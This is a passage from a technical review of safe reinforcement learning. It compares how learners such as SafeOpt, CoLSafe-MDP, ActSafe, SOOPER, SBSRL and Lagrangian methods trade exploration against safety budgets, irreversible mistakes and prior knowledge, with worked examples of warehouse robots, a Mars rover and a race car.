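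Suppose the warehouse changes every 5,000 episodes and learning restarts each time. A is then over budget for 4 per cent of the time and B for 40 per cent, which is the objection to B. On the repayment calculation, B is still the better choice, because it has 3,000 settled episodes in each cycle, 900 more than it needs at $w = 10$. If the changes come more often than every 4,100 episodes, B falls further behind A in every cycle. If they come every 2,000, B is over budget all the time and A for 10 per cent of it.

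Several kinds of change can have this effect. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that a fixed environment can seem to change if it is too complex for the agent to model. The same happens when other agents are learning nearby, because a policy that worked well may work badly once they have changed theirs. Several learning robots in a warehouse could face this problem even if the warehouse layout stayed the same.

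A complete restart is the worst case. An agent may keep most of what it has learned, and then how fast it relearns matters more than how fast it first learned. If B needed 2,000 episodes at first but only 200 after each change, it would be over budget for 7.6 per cent of ten cycles, close to the 4 per cent for A if A started from scratch each time.

Neural networks don't always keep what they have learned, however. Ray and colleagues suggest two tests of this. One changes the safety requirements within the same task and measures how quickly the agent adapts. The other changes the task while the safety requirements stay the same. In that case, the agent could lose its safe behaviour through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what a network has already learned.

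### Many robots at once

If 100 robots each learn separately, the total harm is 100 times as large, with an excess cost of 180,000 for A and 600,000 for B. Their later return is also 100 times as large, so each B robot still needs the same number of episodes to make up the difference. By this calculation, a larger fleet does not weaken the case for B, but it exposes many more people to the robots while they learn.

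Excess cost need not grow with the number of robots if they share data. If 100 B robots pool their experience and update their policy after every delivery, each makes only about 20 unsafe deliveries, and the fleet's total excess cost is 6,000, the same as for one robot. This assumes that a robot learns as much from a delivery in one building as from a delivery in another.

The timing of updates also matters. Suppose the robots pool their data but update only once a day, after 50 deliveries each. The fleet then makes 5,000 deliveries under the initial policy before the first update. Even if that update makes every robot safe, the excess cost is 45,000 for A and 15,000 for B. The order reverses because A's initial policy is more dangerous and A no longer benefits from being able to improve within 200 episodes. A company could avoid running the whole fleet on the initial policy by letting one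 robot learn first and copying its policy to the others, as long as the sites are alike.

### Whether harm to people has a price

The repayment calculations assume that enough return can make up for harm, so which learner is best depends on $w$. Suppose each learner earns no return while it is over budget and then earns its final return afterwards. Over 10,000 episodes, D is best if $w$ is below 26, A is best between 26 and 47, and C is best above 47. With $w = 10$, D is therefore best even though it spends 60 of every 100 steps in a near miss during its first 100 episodes.

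There is a case for using an explicit number to weigh harm against performance. Anyone who runs delivery robots near people accepts some risk, and a safety budget above zero already permits some near misses. A company that chooses a faster robot has traded some safety for speed, even if it never states how much weight it gives to harm.

The people who bear the harm are often not the ones who gain. If a delivery robot breaks a worker's foot, the worker gets little from faster deliveries. Adding up harm and return treats them as if one person received both, which is reasonable for damage to the company's own robot but much less so for injuries to its staff. A constraint avoids this because extra return cannot make up for cost above the budget.

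Ray and colleagues follow this principle in their Safety Gym ranking, but they apply the limit only to the finished policy. If they applied it to every policy during training, only C would pass, even though C has more near-miss steps in total than A and so may injure more people.

One way to avoid choosing $w$ is to set a ceiling on total cost over the whole deployment, including training, and to compare return only among learners that stay below it. With a ceiling of 8,000 near-miss steps, only A would qualify. Someone still has to choose the ceiling and predict whether a learner will stay below it, which is difficult before the learner has started.

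### Mistakes that cannot be undone

These calculations all assume that the agent still works after its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe as an error that cannot be repaired. Their example is a self-driving car that crashes and cannot make up for it, however well it drives afterward.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, after an average of 99 successful deliveries.

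Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected return is a poor objective if one cares about a single agent's long-term performance. In this example, however, the problem comes from taking the expectation over only one trip. If the expectation covers all future trips, including those a destroyed robot cannot make, the safe route has the higher expected total for 23 or more trips.

The per-trip average can be the right measure for an owner with many robots. If replacing a destroyed robot costs less than about 910 points, the direct route still earns more per trip after subtracting replacement costs. This calculation doesn't apply when the robot kills a person, because a person has no replacement price.

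A single agent's results can also differ from the average even if no agent is destroyed. In another example, which Baumann and colleagues take from earlier work, an agent starts with 100 points and bets all its points on each coin toss, gaining 50 per cent for heads and losing 40 per cent for tails. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average has risen to about 110, but three of the four results are below 100. Over many tosses, the average keeps growing by 5 per cent per toss while almost every agent ends up with close to nothing. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, chose less extreme bets but still finished with less than they started with. When early losses shrink the base for later gains, a single agent can do badly even if the average return across many agents is high.

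Regret analysis mostly excludes irreversible mistakes by assumption. Plaut and colleagues distinguish several ways of doing this. Some work resets the agent at regular intervals, as in any episodic analysis. Other work assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent that has made a disastrous, irreversible mistake still counts as successful if it does as well as possible afterwards.

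They use an example called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why theorists need some such assumption. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. An agent that learns only by trying cannot guarantee a good result, however efficient it is. Avoiding both actions doesn't solve the problem either, because one of them may be the best available.

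Plaut and colleagues address this problem by giving the agent a mentor who shows it what to do when asked. The agent asks when its state is unlike any it has seen before, and reuses the advice in similar states. They prove that both the average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall towards zero. But the guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall (regret) over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the average shortfall then takes 16 times as many steps for $n = 1$, and about four million times as many for $n = 10$.

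When mistakes are irreversible, a falling average is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, require the total probability of catastrophe, relative to the mentor's, to approach zero. To see the difference, suppose an agent's chance of catastrophe at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, given that none has happened before. Over 10,000 steps, the average of these chances is only about 0.09 per cent, and it keeps falling. But the probability of getting through all the steps is

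$$\prod_{t=1}^{10{,}000}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{1}{10{,}001}.$$

The agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though it becomes steadily safer. When harm is irreversible, an agent therefore has to reduce the danger fast enough to keep the sum of the remaining risks very small. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that having a mentor does not always make this possible. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

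### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel use reversibility as their safety requirement. They call a decision process ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Baumann and colleagues instead call rewards ergodic if their average over one long run equals the average over many agents.

Irreversibility is a separate problem from change in the environment. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proves that an agent's need to keep learning does not determine whether its environment satisfies an assumption like ergodicity. For example, a robot may be able to recover from any mistake it makes in a warehouse that changes every week.

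Since a helicopter can always crash, Moldovan and Abbeel ask only for a high probability of return. Suppose the agent explores with policy $\pi_o$ from its home state $s_0$, and someone recalls it at time $T$. Then $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_0 \text{ from the state at time } T\big) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings behave.

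The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities, not just certainty that some way back exists. If the robot enters an area with two exits and knows only that one leads home and the other to a trap, a way back exists, but the robot doesn't know which exit to take.

A list of forbidden states would not be enough to ensure safety, because the same state and action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. The agent also cannot plan with its average estimate of the environment, because a policy can look safe in that average but be unsafe in the possible environments that were averaged.

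Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but it sometimes rejects safe moves.

In their Mars experiment, the simulated rover explored an area of 2 by 1 kilometres for 15,000 steps. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter places that it couldn't leave. They measured learning by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell:

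| Required probability of return, $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0 (no safety requirement) | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Even a strict requirement of a 0.98 probability of getting home more than doubled what it learned. So where mistakes are irreversible, caution can make exploration more efficient as well as safer. But the rover learned most at 0.70, which permits up to a 30 per cent chance of not getting home. That risk may be tolerable for a cheap machine, but not for anything carrying people. These figures come from a single stretch of terrain, but Moldovan and Abbeel also found that safety constraints increased the share of the map explored in many randomly generated grid worlds.

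Ray and colleagues object that requiring reversibility rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, a point they credit to Pecka and Svoboda (2014). They accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but consider it irrelevant in many more cases. A surgeon can't undo the removal of a tumour, and shouldn't want to. Even the warehouse robot acts irreversibly if it hands over a parcel and can't take it back.

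The requirement can also be too weak. A robot that runs over a worker's foot may still be able to drive home. The requirement rules out such an accident only if the description of the home state includes the worker's health. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows additional conditions, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of states that people have marked as safe. For a robot among people, reversibility is more useful as one of several conditions than as the definition of safety.

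### Whether efficient exploration is already safe exploration

An agent that learns from fewer trials will usually have fewer accidents before it learns to avoid them. Ray and colleagues note that standard model-free methods without a store of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. An agent trained this way learns to avoid walls mainly by hitting them, so most improvements in its learning efficiency probably make it safer too.

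Safe exploration can be treated as simply good exploration only if the reward includes the right loss for every kind of accident. An accident that loses enough reward then dominates the agent's cumulative regret, so any learner with low regret has to be careful. But choosing these losses raises the same difficulty as setting penalties, and in cases like Heaven or Hell, no agent that relies on its own trials can guarantee low regret.

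Exploration can help the agent in the current episode or in later ones, and it also matters which kind becomes more efficient. A trained delivery robot may slow down at a blind corner to look, because this raises its return on the current delivery. Ordinary training encourages this, since it rewards the agent for doing well within the episode. The random bursts of speed in ε-greedy exploration usually lower the current return, and the training algorithm adds them only to improve later deliveries. One can therefore see research on safe exploration as an attempt to make learning for later episodes less damaging to the current one.

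An engineer might reply that this is just a complicated way to describe preventing accidents, and that the simplest way to prevent them is to use what people already know about the warehouse. The distinction also blurs if the agent learns continuously, without separate episodes, because looking round the corner then helps with the current delivery and all later ones.

Learning about safety faster may at some point slow down other learning. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot for 100 million steps with two methods that raise and lower a penalty on cost. Both methods ended near or within the cost limit, with cost rates 22 and 28 per cent of an unconstrained agent's. But one earned about 5 per cent of that agent's return and the other practically nothing, because they had hardly learned to walk safely. Part of the gap may be return that any safe policy must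 give up. However, with a simpler robot that didn't have to learn to walk, the same methods earned 35 and 57 per cent of the unconstrained agent's return, so the constraint seems to reduce return most when the agent still has a difficult basic skill to learn.

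## Learning without exceeding the safety limit at any stage

Learner C never exceeded its budget, so its time to acceptable safety was zero, but its return never rose above 70, while B's reached 100. Several algorithms aim to keep every policy within the budget from the first episode while still working towards the best return the budget allows. The remaining question is how long they take to perform well.

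How much reward a safe learner loses while it improves depends on where it starts. Suppose it begins with C's policy, which earns 70, and improves steadily until it earns 100 in episode 10,000. Its average shortfall is 15, so its cumulative regret (the sum of its shortfalls) is 150,000. That is less than the 196,000 that A accumulates after it has settled. If the only known safe policy is to stay parked and earn nothing, the average shortfall while the learner improves is 50, and it has to reach 100 within 3,920 episodes to match A.

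### What the agent has to know beforehand

No algorithm can be safe from the first episode without some prior knowledge. As in the Heaven or Hell example, suppose a robot has two untried commands, left and right. One has an expected cost of 10 and the other 0, and the budget is 1. If the robot picks left with probability $p$, its expected cost is $10p$ if left is the dangerous command and $10(1-p)$ if right is. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Whatever the robot does first, it exceeds the budget in at least one of the two cases, and it cannot tell in advance which case it is in. Doing nothing helps only if it is already known to be safe, as it is for most parked robots but not for a helicopter in the air.

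*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". This knowledge can take several forms. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the agent a starting set of safe states, such as the ground around a rover's landing site. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) assumes a starting set of safe policies instead. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) relies on a single cautious policy, the safe policy prior, which must stay within the budget under every model of the system that fits the initial knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from an approximate model with a known limit on its error, and requires at least one policy to stay within the budget, with some margin,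 for every model inside that limit.

The agent also needs an assumption about how far its experience carries over to new situations. Without one, a thousand safe trips down one aisle would give it no information about the next aisle. The usual assumption is smoothness, which means that similar states and actions have similar consequences, with a known limit on how quickly those consequences can change.

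Engineers can get this knowledge from simulators, recorded data or demonstrations, but collecting it can also cause harm. In their simulated tests, Vignola and colleagues allow the policy that collected the initial data to be unsafe. In a real warehouse, that policy's near misses would also have to be counted, even if the algorithm that learns from the data never exceeds the safety limit.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

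If a problem has few states and actions, the agent can count how often each action has led to each next state and use the counts to work out how wrong its estimates may be. It can then assume the highest reward consistent with the data, which makes little-known routes attractive, but also the highest safety cost, which keeps it off those routes until it knows enough about them. Bura and colleagues (2022) combined these assumptions in DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration). According to Wendl and colleagues, DOPE guarantees both safety and near-optimal return, but only for small problems like these.

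The speed of such a learner depends on the margin $\Delta$ by which its known policy stays below the budget. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the best policy costs exactly $d$, but the agent's pessimistic estimate is $d + \varepsilon$, so the agent cannot run this policy all the time. It can, however, choose at random before each episode, running the promising policy with probability $p$ and the known one otherwise. Even on the pessimistic estimate, the expected cost then stays within the budget if

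$$p\,(d+\varepsilon) + (1-p)(d-\Delta) \le d, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \le \frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the agent can run the promising policy in half its episodes if the margin is 0.5, but in only one out of six if the margin is 0.1. The expected cost in those episodes may exceed $d$, which is allowed because the limit applies to the average.

Let $g$ be the return that the agent gives up whenever it runs the known policy. Its expected loss per episode is then $g\varepsilon/(\Delta+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $g\varepsilon/\Delta$. Statistical uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so let $\varepsilon$ be $b/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$, for some constant $b$. Over $K$ episodes, this part of the cumulative regret is at most

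$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{g\,b}{\Delta\sqrt{k}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,g\,b\,\sqrt{K}}{\Delta}.$$

Halving the margin therefore doubles the bound. A known policy that barely meets the budget is safe but almost useless for exploration, because it leaves no room to offset the uncertain cost of anything new. The margin cannot exceed the Slater constant, so a tight budget slows every learner of this type.

### Growing a set of certified states

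An agent that faces many states has to infer the safety of new ones from similar ones it has already visited. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this for problems such as tuning a machine's settings. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. The margin is small near past measurements and large far from them. SafeOpt tests only settings that are safe with high probability according to this model. Each test narrows the margins nearby, so more settings qualify.

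A machine can switch directly from one certified setting to any other, but a robot has to pass through the states in between. As Murali and colleagues point out, certifying a state helps only if the robot can also reach it and leave it safely. In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues added this requirement when they extended the approach to Markov decision processes, and Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP algorithm (2020) added a second phase that optimises the reward. However, the computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

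In September 2026, Murali and colleagues published an algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, that replaces the Gaussian process with running averages over neighbouring states, so the time for each update no longer depends on how much data the agent has. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees count as unsafe. The algorithm is given where each move will take the rover but not how steep the cells are.

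The algorithm works with the tangent of the slope, which must not exceed 0.554 (about 29 degrees), and assumes that it changes by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next. If the upper bound on a cell's slope is 20 degrees, a tangent of 0.364, then the tangent of an adjacent cell is at most 0.444, or about 24 degrees, so the rover can certify that cell as safe without visiting it. A 27-degree cell doesn't let it certify any new cells, because an adjacent one could have a slope of 30.5 degrees.

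In each round of exploration, the rover lists the certified cells from which one move leads to an uncertified cell that might still be safe. It picks the listed cell whose safety estimate has the largest margin of error, drives there on certified cells and takes a measurement. Exploration ends when the margin of error is small enough throughout the certified area. The rover then maximises reward within that area.

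Murali and colleagues prove that the exploration phase takes at most $D \times |S| \times N$ steps, where $D$ is the longest trip between two certified cells, $|S|$ is the number of cells, and $N$ is the number of measurements that bring one cell's error below the chosen target. Their other test uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with trips of up to 38 moves. For a target error of 0.10 in that test, $N$ is 97, so the bound is about 1.5 million steps. They call this a worst case because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty about neighbouring cells. The runs they timed lasted only 50 to 300 iterations.

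The guarantee on the final policy is loose too. Averaging over neighbours leaves an error of at least 0.08 that more data cannot remove. With the discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound on the final shortfall cannot fall below 16.

In the Mars test, CoLSafe-MDP had no safety violations and SNO-MDP had one. CoLSafe-MDP's exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and its mean reward afterwards was 0.981, compared with 0.567. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so at least one of these figures must refer to something other than cells. They acknowledge that their method expands the set of certified states more conservatively and needs more iterations. If the certificates are correct, the additional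 steps take time but are safe.

### Why seeking reward is not enough

The separate exploration phase can be useful because an agent that only pursues reward within the certified set, certifying new states along the way, can fail. In a small grid example, a robot drives from the depot to one cell on each trip, collects the reward there and returns. In every cell it passes, its sensors show whether the adjacent cells are safe.

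| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | reward 5, certified | depot, certified | reward 1, certified | unsafe |
| Row B | unsafe | unsafe | reward 1, safe but not certified | reward 10, safe but not certified |

The robot already knows the rewards in the certified cells, so if it only seeks reward, it goes to A1 on every trip and earns 5. It never visits A3, so it never learns that B3 is safe and never gets to B4. Optimism about reward does not help, because even if the robot assumes that B4 holds a very large reward, the safety rule forbids going there, and the robot has nothing to gain from A3 itself.

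To find the best safe policy, the robot has to make one trip to A3 and one to B3, earning 1 each time instead of 5. It loses 8 in reward on these two trips but more than makes up for this on the next two trips to B4. According to As and colleagues, standard exploration methods can miss the best policy under a safety limit because they look for reward and do not try to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe.

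If B3 were unsafe, no sequence of certified steps would lead to B4. Unsafe policies can separate two safe ones in the same way. A driver at a junction may be safe if she waits for a large gap or pulls out briskly into a smaller one, but not if she pulls out into it hesitantly. An algorithm that starts from waiting and changes its policy in small safe steps will never reach pulling out briskly. The proofs for the methods below therefore either compare the result only with policies the agent can reach through safe steps, or add assumptions that make the best policy reachable.

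### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

A car's position, speed and steering angle vary continuously, so the agent cannot list every possible state or policy. ActSafe handles this case by learning a model of the system's dynamics. For every state and action, the model predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty $\sigma$. The plausible models are all those that agree with the data to within this uncertainty.

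To judge a policy, ActSafe takes its highest expected cost under any plausible model. It then extends the safe set to similar policies. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if, for some policy $\pi'$ already in it,

$$\max_{f \text{ plausible}} J_c(\pi', f) + D(\pi, \pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ limits how much the cost can differ between the two policies. This is the same reasoning as for the rover's neighbouring cells, but applied to policies.

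In the first stage, the agent ignores reward. In each episode, it runs the safe policy with the highest total uncertainty along its path, because it learns the most about the dynamics that way. As the uncertainty shrinks, the pessimistic costs fall and the safe set grows. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to the policy in the safe set with the highest return.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget and the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reachable one. They also give a finite bound on the number of exploration episodes required. Halving $\epsilon$ at least quadruples this bound, and doubling the number of steps per episode multiplies it by at least 64.

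The proof limits only simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy, so the agent could collect very little reward during the first stage. This may be fine for an engineer who can set aside a week for tests, but a warehouse that needs deliveries would have to do without them until that stage ends.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a neural network. They report significantly fewer violations than with other methods, which is a weaker result than no violations.

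### SOOPER: fall back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts from a safe policy prior and decides at every step whether the agent may depart from it. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost:

$$\Phi_t = \underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^\tau c_\tau}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t \underbrace{Q(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic future cost}}.$$

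The estimate $Q$ assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy, and it includes a penalty for every uncertain prediction along the way. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the cautious policy's action.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 1, has incurred a cost of 0.3 on this delivery, and is about to turn into a shortcut. If the pessimistic estimate of the cost of turning in and then driving cautiously is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the robot turns. If the robot hardly knows the aisle, the penalty for uncertainty might raise the estimate to 0.9. The total would then be 1.2, so the robot would take the cautious route. This rule lets the agent use budget that the cautious policy would leave unused.

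Between real episodes, the agent trains on runs simulated with its learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would have switched to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there on. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch, but only where doing so earns more reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings on two tasks, the agent did not learn to rely less on the cautious policy, and costs remained high.

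The agent also receives a bonus in the model for visiting uncertain states. This replaces ActSafe's separate exploration stage, because the agent pursues reward and information at the same time. As a result, Wendl and colleagues can bound cumulative regret. Over $N$ episodes it is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reduce the uncertainty about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ were constant, halving the bound on the average shortfall would take four times as many episodes. But $\Gamma$ grows with the number of episodes, and the bound guarantees a shrinking average only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly $N^{1/7}$. This holds for very smooth dynamics but not for all.

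The constants in the bound can also be huge. The proof needs a cautious policy that randomises its actions, which introduces a factor of $e^{w^2/(2\sigma_a^2)}$, where $w$ is the greatest distance between two actions and $\sigma_a$ is the amount of randomness. For a car with two controls that range from −1 to 1, this factor is about 55 at $\sigma_a = 1$ and nearly 9 million at $\sigma_a = 0.5$. The theorem shows that SOOPER improves eventually, but nobody could use it to predict how long a warehouse would have to wait for that improvement.

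On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER continue under the correct ones. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and it performed at least as well as the other methods wherever they stayed within the budget.

SOOPER then learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, sending it a new command sixty times a second. It started with a cautious policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept the average cost within the budget throughout. In a second version, the cautious policy was trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. The reward again rose while the cost stayed within the limit.

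The theory behind SOOPER requires random disturbances of a particular form, but in simulation the agent also stayed safe when Wendl and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a random error of up to 0.25 to every command, on a scale from −1 to 1. They attribute this to the cautious starting policy, so the agent might not have stayed safe with a less cautious one.

### SBSRL: test each policy on many sampled models

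Finding the worst plausible model exactly is computationally intractable. Vignola and colleagues criticize existing methods for replacing this search with heuristics, or with penalties that can make the agent too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead draws a limited number $M$ of complete models at random, each a guess at how the system behaves. It allows a policy only if the expected cost stays below the budget, minus a small safety margin, in every model. As data come in, the algorithm adjusts the models wherever they contradict the measurements.

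The method is safe if at least one of the models is close enough to the truth. For a system whose state consists of $q$ numbers, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\left(1 - e^{-q\,(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\right)}.$$

Here $B$ limits the error of the initial model, $\zeta$ is the required closeness, and $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as the requirement gets stricter. With $B = 1$, $\varphi(\zeta) = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,200 models for a state of four numbers and about 109,000 for seven.

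The safety allowance, which covers the gap between the closest model and the truth, has to be smaller than the known policy's margin. Otherwise the algorithm would reject even the policy it started with. A smaller margin therefore requires a smaller $\zeta$ and more models, which increases computing time.

SBSRL also explores differently, maximizing reward over safe policies whose total uncertainty along the chosen path exceeds a threshold. This condition has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. Once no safe policy meets it, there is little left to learn within the safe set, so the algorithm stops exploring and returns the most rewarding safe policy. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best reachable one. As with ActSafe, the proof covers only the final policy.

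In simulation, SBSRL approached the best return on a pendulum swing-up task sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which explored for three and five episodes respectively before pursuing reward. A version of SBSRL that checked the budget only against the average model, instead of against each sampled model, exceeded the budget on both tasks tested.

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on hardware, using the same kind of race car as Wendl and colleagues. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and trained their models on these. SBSRL then drove the car for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. Its reward rose above the starting policy's, and its cost stayed within the budget of 15. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

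The simulations with Gaussian processes used 30 models and the car experiments used 5 neural networks, far fewer than the formula requires. Vignola and colleagues say that the theorems do not apply to the version with neural networks. Their main simulations also drew the models in a way the theory does not cover. The good safety record is therefore evidence that the idea works on these tasks, but it does not confirm the proof.

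In further simulations, with 25 runs per task, SBSRL earned more reward than SOOPER while both stayed safe. Krause and As co-wrote all three papers, and Wendl also contributed to the SBSRL paper, so the people making these comparisons know the methods well but are not independent of them.

### When the guarantees hold

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all limit the expected cost per episode, not each event. On the race car, the cost measures the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the SBSRL test used a budget of 15, chosen to let the car brush against the tyres. The published curves for the car are averages over three or five repetitions, so they can stay below the limit even if a single run exceeds it. CoLSafe-MDP certifies every state the agent enters, but it requires a finite grid where the result of each move is known in advance. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both list limits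 on individual states as an unsolved problem for their methods.

The guarantees also hold only with probability $1-\delta$. This probability covers a whole course of learning rather than each episode separately, so the guarantee is fairly strong for one robot. But if 100 robots learn separately with $\delta = 0.05$, up to five of them, on average, may exceed the budget at some point.

A more serious condition is that the agent's uncertainty must be realistic. In the Mars example, suppose the slope jumps from 20 degrees to 31 degrees between two adjacent cells, as it might at a crater's edge. The tangent then changes by 0.24, three times the assumed maximum. The rover certifies that the second cell's slope is at most 24 degrees and drives onto it. More data from the gentle side would not have prevented the mistake.

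Methods that use neural networks usually measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. For example, if a warehouse robot has only operated around day-shift workers, its networks may agree on a wrong prediction of how night-shift workers will behave. Its safety check will then add hardly any penalty for uncertainty.

All of these methods also assume that the dynamics stay the same. ActSafe never removes a policy from its safe set, and CoLSafe-MDP is designed so that its certified set does not shrink. This is sensible when the dynamics are fixed, because correct certificates stay correct. But if someone moves the warehouse shelves, the agent keeps certificates for the old layout. The guarantees therefore do not cover the frequent changes that made a short time to safety valuable.

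The three methods for continuous control learn in episodes, so the system has to return to a starting state after each one. Vignola and colleagues note that manual resets are difficult to arrange in practice. A delivery robot resets itself when it returns to its depot, as long as it can still drive. There is no such reset for a robot that works without breaks or a patient under continuous treatment.

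Caution also slows learning. When Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty, lowering it raised returns but kept the cost within the limit less reliably. Better prior knowledge can recover some of the lost speed. In one simulated task, they halved the radius of a robot's goal and gave SOOPER a cautious policy, trained on the larger goal, to fall back on. A version that could only brake when in doubt also stayed within the limit but learned more slowly, even though its learned policy started from the same training. Two versions that had to learn the task from scratch, one with each fallback, had still not mastered it after 200 episodes.

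## Learning to be safe when early violations are allowed

The guarantees in the previous section depend on prior knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe. Most deep-learning methods start without such knowledge, using an untrained neural network. They exceed the budget for a while and learn from the costs they incur how to get back under it. How long the agent remains unsafe therefore depends largely on how quickly those costs change its behaviour.

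### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods turn the safety limit into a penalty and adjust its size during training. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm measures the cost and changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

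The algorithm then moves the policy a small step towards the one that scores best under the new penalty weight. The learning rate $\eta$ determines how fast the penalty weight changes.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 4 near-miss steps per delivery and $\eta = 1$. Each policy update raises the expected number of near-miss steps by 2, because faster driving earns more reward, and lowers it by the multiplier $\lambda$. The robot starts at 6 near-miss steps per delivery, with $\lambda = 0$.

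| Update | Cost before | Cost minus budget | New multiplier | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

A multiplier of 2 would hold the cost steady. But when the cost first reaches the budget, after update 2, the multiplier has already risen to 4, so the robot keeps getting more cautious. The multiplier then falls to 0 while the robot is under budget. The sixth update takes the cost back to 6, and the cycle starts again. The average cost is exactly 4, but the robot never becomes acceptably safe because it exceeds the budget in every cycle.

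A multiplier that rises slowly prolongs the first violation. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of methods for simulated driving, started the multiplier at 0 and gave it a learning rate of 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the policy's. At that rate, if the predicted future cost exceeds its limit by 10, the multiplier needs 10,000 updates to reach 1. The method requires the policy to adapt faster than the multiplier, which limits how high the multiplier's rate can be set. When Zhang and colleagues raised it, performance sometimes fell dramatically.

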